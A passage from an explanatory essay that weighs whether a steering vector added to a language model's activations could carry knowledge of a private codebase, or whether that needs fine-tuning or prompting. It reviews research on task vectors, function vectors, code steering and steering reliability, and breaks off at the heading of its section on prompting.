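# Can a steering vector carry knowledge of a codebase, or does that take fine-tuning?

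## What a steering vector is, and the proposal to put a codebase in one

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a language model's internal state while the model is running, in order to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay the same. Researchers have mostly used steering vectors to change how a model behaves, for example to make it flatter the user less or refuse more often.

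In May 2026, the software engineer Sean Goedecke asked whether a steering vector could stand in for a concept that takes a great many tokens to express. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, a short word or a piece of a longer one.) He raised the question under the heading "Steering as data compression" in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*. Such a vector would free a large part of the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. He described this as shifting a concept from the model's "working memory" into its "implicit memory", and his example was knowledge of his own codebase. He reasoned that when GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, speed-reads a codebase, some of what it gains must be somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. He suggested that it might be possible to extract that into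 "a very large steering vector".

He would be surprised if it worked. He guessed that familiarity with a codebase is sophisticated enough to need a full fine-tune, meaning further training that can change all of the model's weights. But he said the vector "at least seems possible".

The question had only just become practical for people like Goedecke. Steering needs direct access to a model's activations, which a company's API does not give. He was writing about a week after the first release of DwarfStar 4 (DS4), a program that runs a single open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the user's own machine and includes steering. Its creator antirez, known for the database Redis, says it needs 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory. He also reports that, for the first time, he uses a local model for serious work he would normally take to Claude or GPT.

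The example here is a private codebase of 100,000 tokens, perhaps ten thousand lines, and an open model with 8 billion weights. The model has 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers wide, which are ordinary dimensions at that size. A company wrote the code after the model's training data ends, so the code cannot have been in that data. Lucky guesses aside, a right answer about the code therefore has to come from text in the prompt, new training, or the vector.

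### What a model has after reading the code

The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it up through the 32 layers. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the update rule for one layer like this:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Both blocks add their outputs to x rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every token has its own. At any layer, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks so far have added to it. Steering is possible because a vector from outside the model can be added to this sum in the same way.

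The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Attention carries information from one token to another, because attention heads read from the residual streams of the current token and all the tokens before it (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). At each layer, each token produces a key and a value. A later token produces a query, compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens, and takes in a mixture of their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token the model reads.

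Once the 8-billion-parameter model has read the codebase, its cache holds keys and values for 100,000 tokens at each of 32 layers. When the model is then asked about a function, attention at the question's tokens can retrieve the relevant information from the tokens where the code defines that function. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which attention heads can recover information that the model wrote at another token's position many layers earlier. Goedecke is right that the knowledge must be somewhere in the activations, but those activations span 100,000 positions at 32 layers, and an ordinary steering vector is only the size of the activation at one position and one layer.

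### Adding the vector

The edit itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's residual stream at a chosen layer, α is a number that sets the strength, and v is the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as h and is the same for every question. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, note that people often apply the edit to every token the model generates, and that the model then uses the altered values in all later computation.

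*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, injected concepts into Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. To make each vector, the experimenters ran the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average recording for 100 unrelated nouns. Each vector was 5,376 numbers long. In most experiments, they added the vector at layer 37 with α = 4.

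α cannot go up indefinitely. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that larger multipliers made the model's open-ended writing worse, and had to limit the range. The guide to DS4's steering feature, DS4's *Directional Steering*, warns that a model under too strong an edit turns repetitive, ignores the prompt or starts to lose factual content. That last symptom would be an awkward one in a vector whose whole purpose is to supply facts.

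What could "very large" mean in Goedecke's proposal? The v in the formula can't be longer than the residual stream is wide. The natural way to make it bigger is to add a different vector at every layer, which for the 8-billion-parameter model comes to 32 × 4,096, or 131,072 numbers. DS4 already stores its steering files in this shape, with one direction of 4,096 numbers for each of 43 layers. Its edit is a different one, though:

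y′ = y − s · d · (d·y)

Here y is the output of a block, d is the stored direction, scaled to length 1, and s is the strength. The product d·y measures how far y already points along d, and the edit shrinks or stretches that part of y. Setting s to 1 removes it, and setting s to −1 doubles it. If y has no component along d, the edit changes nothing. This works well for adjusting verbosity, since every answer is verbose to some degree. It works poorly for adding facts that the activations don't contain, so the codebase vector would have to be the additive kind.

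### Extracting a vector: "respond tersely"

The commonest way to get v is to record activations and subtract. Goedecke's example is a vector for short answers. Take a hundred prompts. Run the model on each of them twice, once as it stands and once with the words "respond tersely" appended, and record the activations at the same layer both times. For each prompt, subtract the plain recording from the terse one, and then average the hundred differences. In theory, adding that average at the same layer makes the model terse on any new prompt, without the words. In symbols, with h⁺ for the recordings with the instruction and h⁻ for those without:

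v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Any single difference mixes the effect of the instruction with the peculiarities of that prompt, and averaging lets the peculiarities cancel. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best choice if the goal is one fixed v that brings h⁻ + v as close as possible to h⁺, measured by squared distance and averaged over all the pairs. This follows from the fact that a mean minimises squared error. They also point out that the best vector on average need not be the best for any particular input.

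A prompt with two extra words has more tokens, so the two recordings don't line up, and someone has to choose which token to read. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by building pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the final answer letter, which showed the behaviour they wanted in one version and its opposite in the other. They read the activations at that letter. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the resulting vectors worked best at around layer 13, and they shifted the multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours in the study. The model praised a user's plan to eat only dessert when the sycophancy vector was added at strength 2, and advised against it at −2. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varies only the source text and the reading position, and studies how the steering changes.

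DS4 ships with a verbosity example similar to Goedecke's, made from 100 pairs of terse and detailed prompts. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering and 67 with the terse direction amplified.

To apply the recipe to the codebase, you would write a few hundred questions about the code and put each to the model twice, once after the full 100,000 tokens of code and once without them. You would read the residual stream at the last token of the question, where the wording is the same in both runs, and average the differences between the two runs across all the questions. This is mathematically possible, and trying it would take an afternoon or so on a machine that can hold the long prompts. It is harder to say what the average would contain.

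The model could already write tersely, and the vector only prompted it to do so. This is usually called elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability or a fact it already has. Much of the impressive steering work on code is elicitation too. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes an experiment by Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha on StarCoderBase, a family of code models. Lucchetti and Guha renamed variables and removed type annotations, which doesn't change a program's meaning, until the model predicted a wrong type. A vector extracted from pairs of original and altered programs then restored many of the right predictions, and vectors from Python code even helped with TypeScript. The model evidently had the skill already, and the edits had interfered with it. But when someone asks for the name of a function in the private codebase, the model has no such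 knowledge to elicit.

### Fitting a vector instead

The other way to get v is to train it. The model's weights stay frozen, and v starts at some initial value. Each training step runs the model with v added, measures the probability it gives the desired text, and adjusts v by gradient descent to raise that probability. This works even on very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* investigates vectors optimised on one input each. For the codebase, the training data would be questions and correct answers, and training would adjust v until the model gave those answers without seeing the code.

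This kind of vector is called a fitted vector, while the subtraction recipe produces an extracted vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fitted vectors as more effective. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares the two kinds on tasks where a model has to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London. The obvious extracted vector is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename, and it works well at early layers. The fitted vector also works, but it points in an almost unrelated direction, and fitting again from another random seed gives a vector that has little in common with the previous one. Apparently, many different vectors can produce the same effect. So if the subtraction recipe failed on a codebase, that would count against Goedecke's proposal as he worded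 it, but it would not show that no vector could carry the knowledge.

### Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations.

For the codebase, prompting means placing the code in the context window, where the model computes a KV cache from it. A full fine-tune means continuing to train the model on the code, or on questions and answers about it, with all 8 billion weights allowed to change. Ostermann and colleagues note that full fine-tuning takes a lot of hardware and that the model may lose abilities it had before.

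LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin matrices have 131,072 entries in total, under 1% of the number in the original. A steering vector with a separate part for each of 32 layers happens to have the same number of entries.

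Equal size doesn't make them equivalent. Call the original matrix W, the trained addition ΔW, and the activation that comes in x. The layer now computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

and the extra term, ΔWx, varies with x. It can be one thing when the question is about invoices and another when it is about logins. Steering adds αv in both cases. A weight change is in this sense an input-dependent change to the activations, and a steering vector is a fixed one. (The fixed vector's effect on the final answer can still vary with the question, because the later layers respond to the sum h + αv and not to v alone. How far that can stretch is an empirical matter.)

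### What "knows my codebase" could mean

People say that a colleague knows a codebase when they mean quite different things. Suppose the 100,000 tokens are a billing system.

At the level of conventions and style, the model would write code that matches the rest of the codebase, using the team's preferred date library and wrapping errors in the same way. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) did something similar with steering in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They extracted vectors for pairs of programming languages and libraries, and in three open code models these pushed the output strongly towards the chosen one, often even when the prompt asked for the other. DS4's guide likewise recommends its method for coarse behaviour, topic or style, and adds that it "is not a fine-tune". However, the models must already have known those languages and libraries,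 and they would probably not know a company's own error wrapper.

Knowledge of a codebase also includes single facts, such as that the function `close_invoice` takes an account number and a currency, and that it is defined in `ledger/settle.py`. One line of the code determines each fact, and general programming skill is not enough to work it out.

The hardest level is relations among many parts of the code. An example is working out what breaks if `close_invoice` starts returning nothing where it used to raise an error. That depends on every place that calls the function, what each caller assumes, and perhaps a nightly job in another folder that relies on the error to stop. The answer may not be stated anywhere in the code and has to be inferred from a dozen files together.

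A model could do well at one level and badly at the next. If it had learned only the conventions, it would write plausible code in the house style but call functions that don't exist, which is arguably worse than code that doesn't match the style. An engineer who wants to remove the 100,000 tokens from the context window presumably wants the model to know at least the facts, and the relations if possible, so a vector that transferred only style would fall well short of what Goedecke had in mind.

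His question has drawn three kinds of answer. The argument for extraction is that reading the code already produces an understanding of it in the model, and a difference of activations could save that understanding for reuse. The argument for training, which is Goedecke's own guess, is that such knowledge is too intricate for one fixed vector and has to go into the weights. The argument for prompting is that the code, or the relevant part of it, can simply go into the context window, where the model can already use it.

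## The case that familiarity with a codebase could be extracted as a vector

Anyone with an open model can run a question with and without the code in the prompt and record the activations at the question's last token each time. The difference between the two is the change that reading the code made at that token. Whoever builds the codebase vector can therefore use this difference as a target and measure how close any candidate vector comes to it.

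For a single question, adding the recorded difference to the last layer's activation at the last position gives the model without the code the same next-token probabilities as the model with it, because the model computes the next token from that activation alone. This works whether the question is about an argument of `close_invoice` or about everything that would break if the function changed. It isn't very useful, though, because you had to put the code in the prompt to get the difference, and at the last layer the difference encodes little more than the next token of the answer.

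The case for extraction requires that a model reading a long text condense part of it into a form that stays the same from one question to the next. Models seem to do this with at least one kind of text, a list of worked examples.

### Condensing examples into a vector

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it writes "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the model still needs the examples once it has processed them.

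They showed the model the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the activation at the last arrow, at a layer somewhere in the middle. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and, at the same layer, overwrote the arrow's activation with the recording. The recording can't contain anything about corn, because the word wasn't in the prompt when they made it. They call it a task vector. (Overwriting isn't quite the additive edit h + αv, but it also puts in just one vector, at one position and one layer.)

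The experiments covered 18 tasks, such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Every answer was a single token. Without examples, the models were right only 10–20% of the time, since a prompt like "France →" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a capital. With the task vector, they kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt.

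Results for individual tasks vary widely around the average. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on past tenses was 1% with no examples, 98% with examples and 100% with the vector. For French-to-English translation, the figures were 25%, 72% and 54%. The smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, got 76% of English-to-Spanish translations right with examples and 26% with the vector.

Two further checks support the view that the vector holds the task itself. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task, using different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors clustered by task. They also injected one task's vector while the prompt contained examples of another task, and the model mostly did the injected task. With past-tense examples in the prompt and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

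The paper describes in-context learning as "compressing" the examples into a single vector, which is very close to Goedecke's "data compression". In LLaMA 7B, which has the same width and number of layers (32) as the example model here, that vector has only 4,096 numbers.

But the clustering is also a reason to doubt that a vector could carry knowledge of a codebase. Vectors from different sets of examples came out much alike, so they had presumably lost most of the details of each set and kept the task the sets had in common. That is ideal for capturing a task, but a codebase vector would have to keep the details.

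### A vector as a function pointer

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found much the same thing and then looked for the parts of the model responsible. They first took many prompts with examples of antonyms and averaged the last token's activation at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When they added this average to prompts without examples, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

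To do better, they went down to individual attention heads. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with good examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. In those shuffled runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
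4. Rank the heads by this rise, averaged over all the tasks, and for each task add up the average outputs of the best ones.

They call the sum a function vector. For GPT-J, the sum includes only 10 of the model's 448 heads. On six representative tasks with no examples in the prompt, adding the vector about a third of the way through the model's layers raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. On 34 other tasks, the two models reached 46.1% and 74.2%. These figures count only queries the model already got right with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing skill the vector brings out. More recent work, such as *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), tests function vectors on similar word-sized tasks in newer models, including Gemma-2 and Mistral.

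Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences, which matters to anyone hoping to extract a vector in one setting and use it in another. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

The vectors can also be added and subtracted to some extent. To build a vector for "give the capital of the last country in this list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-J with ten examples of the combined task in its prompt. The same arithmetic failed badly for translating the last word into French (6%, compared with 45% with examples in the prompt).

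Todd and colleagues write that a function vector "does not directly perform a task" but triggers a procedure that the model already has. They compare it to a program's reference to one of its own functions. Such a reference takes up a few bytes however long the function is, and it is useless in a program that doesn't contain the function. The capital-city vector works for countries that never appeared in the examples, so the capitals must come from the model's weights. This probably explains how a vector of only 4,096 numbers can have such a large effect.

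*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which would limit the tasks it can express.

Someone who believes in extraction can accept all of this and still argue that much of what makes a codebase familiar might also be pointers, such as that it is a billing system, uses a certain web framework, and handles errors in the functional style. The model knows from its training what each of those means, so a vector would only have to pick them out.

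### Steering models that write code

Type prediction is the best-studied case of steering on code. Python and TypeScript let programmers leave out type annotations, and a model can fill in a missing one from how the code uses the variable. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) gives the full results of the StarCoderBase experiment mentioned earlier, in which harmless edits led the model to predict wrong types and a vector often corrected the predictions. The programs came from GitHub, and the edits included renaming types as well as variables. In one 70-line program, the right type for an argument called `config` was `dict`. Renaming the argument to `__tmp0` led the model to predict `Repository`, a type it had made up.

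They applied the subtraction recipe to up to 2,000 pairs of original and edited programs. They then added the vector at five neighbouring layers while the model worked on edited programs not used to make it. Without steering, the model's accuracy on these test programs is zero, because they kept only programs it got wrong. A random vector serves as the control, since almost any disturbance might occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

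These are the results for StarCoderBase-1B, the smaller of the two models, on Python:

| Edits to the program | Vector from Python code | Vector from TypeScript code | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Annotations removed | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| Variables renamed | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| All kinds of edit | 36% | 27% | 16% |

The first row is impressive, and the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well, at 84%. The result for renamed variables is much weaker, since the steering vector fixed 24% of the errors and random noise fixed 17%. The TypeScript column probably supports the case for extraction best. A vector made from one language restored predictions in another with different syntax, so it must act on something more abstract that the two languages share, not just boost particular words.

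The 2024 version also compares steering with fine-tuning, and this result most directly challenges Goedecke's guess. Lucchetti and Guha trained StarCoderBase-1B on the Python programs with renamed types for five passes through the data. On programs outside the training set, the fine-tuned model matched the steered model's accuracy within the first pass, and they judge the two methods about equally effective. However, they made this comparison for only one model and one kind of edit, the one on which steering did best. They did not repeat it for renamed variables, where steering left three quarters of the errors in place and fine-tuning had more room to do better.

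In a later version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) extended the work to five models from four families, including Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edit, steering in the later middle layers corrected 50–60% of the errors, depending on the model. When only types were renamed, it corrected up to 80%. Prompting with two examples of edited programs, with the right types filled in, almost always did worse than steering. So a vector can sometimes bring out an ability that a prompt doesn't, although two examples is a fairly weak test of prompting.

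The same version reports that steering was good at fixing types that would cause an error but much worse at making vague types precise. Sometimes the model's answer was legal but vague, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. This is a bad sign for a codebase vector, because the project itself often defines the precise type.

These results are limited evidence about a private codebase, for two reasons. The program was in the prompt the whole time, so the vector didn't have to carry any information about it. Most of the models had also seen the original source files in training, as Lucchetti and Guha note.

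### Choosing a language or a library

The study by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to the conventions of a codebase because it looks at which language or library a model uses. They worked with five pairs: Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, NumPy and CuPy, Matplotlib and Seaborn, and the C++ libraries STL and Boost. For most pairs, they had ChatGPT write 100 prompts asking for one option, 100 asking for the other, and 100 neutral ones. They again made the vector by subtraction, this time averaging over the last few tokens of each prompt. They used half of the prompts to pick the best layer and the other half to test the vector, which they added to every token. They then used another model, Qwen3-32B, to identify the language or library in each answer.

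Without steering, the three models nearly always chose popular options, such as Python and NumPy, on neutral prompts. In CodeGemma-7B, the vector often determined the language or library almost completely. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was about as easy to steer overall, though less so towards rarer choices, and Llama3.1-8B responded more weakly and less evenly. The vectors overrode contrary prompts most reliably when steering towards common choices.

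Steering worked worst for Boost and CuPy, which the models rarely use on their own. Steering them toward Seaborn was also hard when the prompt pushed the other way. Steering too strongly again made the output repetitive or cut the code off halfway. The judge model checked only which library an answer used, so the results don't show whether the steered code was any good.

Other work also supports this case, with similar caveats. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that a single direction in the residual stream governs whether a model's code is correct, in two open models of up to 7 billion parameters. To push models towards one programming language when writing scientific code, Sharma and Raman first tried a fixed edit to a single neuron, which failed when the prompt style or model size changed. They then built a system that chooses a steering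 vector for each prompt.

### How far this gets towards a codebase

In its most ambitious form, the argument is that one vector could hold a codebase's whole house style. That style is largely a series of choices among things the model has already seen, such as which date library or test framework to use, and whether to throw exceptions or return error codes. If each choice has a direction, and directions can be added, their sum could be that vector. This seems plausible enough to be worth trying. But Rahman and colleagues steered one pair at a time, and Todd and colleagues had mixed results when they combined just three vectors, so a sum of thirty might well work poorly.

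Even then, the vector would capture only conventions and style, and only conventions the model already knew. Every experiment here elicited knowledge or skills the model already had. It knew the capitals and the past tenses, could infer types, and could write TensorFlow. Rahman and colleagues had trouble with Boost and CuPy, which suggests that even elicitation gets harder as the target becomes rarer in the training data.

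These results don't extend to single facts, such as the arguments of `close_invoice`, or to relations among many parts of the code. None of these studies showed that a vector could restore a fact the model had read only in its prompt, once that text was removed.

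## The case that such knowledge needs training

Goedecke doubts that a steering vector could carry knowledge of a codebase, for the same reason he doubts that one could make a model more intelligent. A vector for intelligence "might be almost coextensive with the entire set of weights", and finding it would then amount to training a smart model. He considered intelligence because he was looking for something steering could do that prompting couldn't. He thinks telling a model "you are an expert" no longer helps, because current models already behave that way by default.

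Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A steering vector for a concept as rich as intelligence would have to contain nearly everything in the model's weights.
2. Finding that vector is therefore the same problem as training the model.
3. Knowledge of a codebase is probably rich enough for the same to be true of it.
4. So giving a model that knowledge takes training, and probably a full fine-tune.

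The first step describes something impossible if read literally. Even a vector with a separate part for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model has only 131,072 numbers, or one for every 61,000 weights. Goedecke presumably means that anything that could do the job would be far too big to count as a steering vector.

The conclusion is also stronger than the preceding steps support. Training can leave some or even all of a model's weights unchanged, since fitting a steering vector is training too. Goedecke ends his post with the milder claim that training achieves ambitious steering goals "more efficiently". He says in a footnote that fine-tuning models on codebases has mostly disappointed the companies that tried it, so he is arguing that training is necessary, not that it is enough.

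He observes that the big AI companies have full access to their models' activations, yet train their models when they want them to behave differently. As far as he knows, Anthropic works on steering mainly for interpretability and safety. This is weak evidence, because companies that already train models have little need of a cheaper substitute, and none of them is trying to put knowledge of one customer's codebase into a vector. He later added two points in steering's favour from antirez: changing the weights can damage a model's abilities more than steering does, and steering can be switched on only when someone needs it.

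### Replacing GPT-2's activations

Goedecke supports his argument with a thought experiment about GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. If someone replaced GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model that has the same architecture, the output would get much better. Goedecke argues that the intelligence behind this improvement would come from the steering, which carries the stronger model's activations, rather than from GPT-2.

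That is true of the swap, but a steering vector is chosen once, before anyone asks a question. The swap uses the stronger model's activations, which are different for every token of every prompt, so someone has to run the stronger model on each prompt to get them. With the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter model, a 500-token prompt requires about 66 million replacement numbers, and the next prompt requires a new set.

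A fixed swap would reuse one recording of the stronger model for every prompt. If you recorded it answering a question about French history and pasted the result over GPT-2's activations during a chemistry question, you would get an answer about French history. If you instead averaged recordings from thousands of prompts and added the average to GPT-2's own activations, they would still contain the chemistry question, but the average would have lost most of what made each recording useful. The thought experiment shows that a large enough input-dependent change can replace a model, but it is very little evidence about what fixed vectors can do.

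For more on the idea, Goedecke refers readers to his essay *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, which is about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. He argues that the more sophisticated a probe is, the less you should trust it. He can't read German well enough to recognise a verb, but a mind-reader who knew German could still find a pattern in his brain that goes with German verbs by piecing together his reactions to various letter combinations, and the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. For this reason, researchers keep their probes simple. They also check a finding by boosting the pattern the probe found to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

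A codebase vector is meant to supply facts that the model lacks, so the knowledge can come from the steering as long as the steering stays small and needs little compute. The same thing would be an error in a study of what the model already knows. For a codebase vector, it would become a problem if the steering needed a second model to reread the code for every question.

### How a codebase differs from intelligence

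No prompt would make GPT-2 as capable as GPT-5.5, but the 8-billion-parameter model can already answer questions about the billing system when the code is in its context window, with no change to its weights. So it has the skill to use the knowledge, and some of its activations lead to right answers. It lacks only the content of 100,000 tokens, which is tiny next to everything it learned in training. Treating intelligence and knowledge of a codebase alike seems to me the weakest point in the argument. Goedecke's own examples show the difference, since he chose intelligence because you can't prompt for it and the codebase because you can, if you use a great many tokens.

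Someone who favours training can reply that a model answering questions about a codebase in its context needs the whole KV cache, and draws on different parts of it for different questions. This shows that the weights don't have to change, but not that one vector could replace the cache.

When Goedecke calls the concept "sophisticated enough to require a full fine-tune", he could mean any of three things:

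- **Too much information.** A codebase may contain more than a vector can hold. A longer vector, or several of them, would then help.
- **Too input-dependent.** Each question may need a different change to the activations, in which case a fixed vector would fail at any size.
- **No single direction.** The differences between runs with and without the code may point in so many directions that their average is short and useless.

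Researchers have studied the possibility that there is no single direction in some detail, though for behaviours and not for codebases.

### Is there a direction to find?

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the subtraction method that Panickssery and colleagues had used on seven behaviours to 40 datasets. Most of these test a model's personality or opinions using questions with two possible answers. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured how much the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour over the one that didn't. If the vector works on a question, this preference should rise steadily with the strength, so they used the slope as their score.

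For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came merely from how the answers were labelled. For certain behaviours, the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled B, and for others when it was labelled A, even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the labels before extracting the vector.

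Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. If that applies to codebases too, switching to a better model might not help much, although both models are now old. The vectors usually kept working when the prompts changed, but they tended to transfer less well to prompts that changed the unsteered model's behaviour. Although this correlation was weak, Tan and colleagues still see it as a problem, because people often want to steer a model to do things it doesn't normally do. Answering questions about code it has never seen is an extreme case.

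In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering works so badly for some behaviours. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model, with 250 examples to make each vector and 500 to test it. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. They then measured the cosine similarity between individual activation differences and their average, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences mostly pointed the same way as the average. In the six least steerable, they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Datasets whose differences were more closely aligned tended to show larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

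In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun also compares lengths. Write Δᵢ for the difference h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ on question i, and v for the average of all of them. The ratio is

R = mean(‖Δᵢ‖) / ‖v‖

R is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as their directions diverge, because vectors in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Braun found values of about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. The relative spread in the lengths of the differences was similar for both groups, so he attributes the gap to disagreement in direction.

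If all the differences have the same length, a ratio of R means that their average cosine similarity with v is 1/R and that v accounts for 1/R² of their squared length. That share is a quarter at R = 2 and a sixteenth at R = 4. So a vector can steer a behaviour well even if it leaves out three quarters of what changes in a typical activation. But the average leaves out whatever is specific to each question, and for a codebase that includes facts the vector would need to carry, such as which arguments `close_invoice` takes.

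To see how much of that is lost, split each question's difference into a part c that all the questions share and a part uᵢ that belongs to question i alone. The average over N questions is

v = c + (1/N) Σ uᵢ

The shared part, c, might encode that this is a billing system in Python with certain conventions. The arguments of `close_invoice` would be in one of the uᵢ. If the 300 questions are about unrelated facts, averaging reduces that uᵢ to one three-hundredth of its strength. Multiplying v by 300 would restore it, but would also multiply c and the other 299 parts. Using more questions makes the average more stable but doesn't fix this dilution. In Braun's data, 150 examples gave nearly the same vector as 500 for most behaviours, including ones where steering worked poorly.

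Anyone who tries the recipe on a codebase can easily compute R, but a low value wouldn't prove much. Braun also tried putting instructions before the questions, which encouraged the behaviour in one run and discouraged it in the other. The differences then agreed far better, and as few as ten pairs gave an almost stable vector, but these vectors steered no more reliably than the rest. He tested every vector on questions without instructions, which may have put these at a disadvantage. The codebase recipe also compares runs with different text before the question, so its differences might agree simply because one run in each pair contains 100,000 tokens of code. A sensible control would put the same amount of another company's code in the second run.

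A large activation difference wouldn't suggest that the vector will steer well either. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference and the quality of the steering across 50 behaviours. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours steer better when the two sets of activations are well separated, but they measured the gap relative to the spread within each set, not its raw size.

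Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple an edit for some behaviours, which seem to need a more flexible one. He also warns that a very flexible edit can overfit the examples used to make it. His conclusion supports part of Goedecke's guess, but many edits are more flexible than a fixed vector and much smaller than a full fine-tune.

The evidence is also narrower than Goedecke's claim, because it comes from multiple-choice questions about behaviour and from extracted vectors. Braun points out that he found a correlation, and that agreement among the differences and good steering may both result from the model having a clean linear representation of the behaviour. The results have little bearing on fitted vectors, which don't depend on that agreement.

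### Do stronger models resist steering?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the range of usable steering strengths may shrink as models improve, until no strength works. The model recovers from steering that is too weak and becomes incoherent when steering is too strong.

The evidence is a small, informal experiment that the author had Claude run on Google's Gemma 3 models. The aim was to make the models answer "owl" when asked "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. Claude also gave the models five simple Python problems to check whether they still worked. At some steering strengths, the smaller models answered "owl" and still handled the Python problems. The larger models became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions,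 tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend with size.

The author suspects that it is unusually hard to steer a model towards false facts, but says that being "not very good at steering" may have contributed. Commenters objected that this was the simplest kind of steering, and suggested using more layers and more varied questions. One reported finding no clear limit to a method that works through the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters.

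*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* provides some more formal evidence that larger models recover from steering. Its experiments pushed models off their task with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into recognisable patterns. With the steering still on, Llama 3.3 70B returned to the task partway through its answer 3.8% of the time, compared with under 1% for the smaller models. Switching off 26 of the autoencoder's features reduced the recoveries by a quarter, so part of the mechanism is evidently inside the model.

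A rate of 3.8% is low, and in those runs the steering worked against the task, whereas a good codebase vector would help with it. The caracara experiment is also an imperfect comparison, because the vector had to override a fact that the models already knew. The 8-billion-parameter model has no competing memory of `close_invoice`. Still, neither experiment can rule out that the model would become incoherent at the strength needed to make it state the right arguments.

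## The case that prompting already does the job

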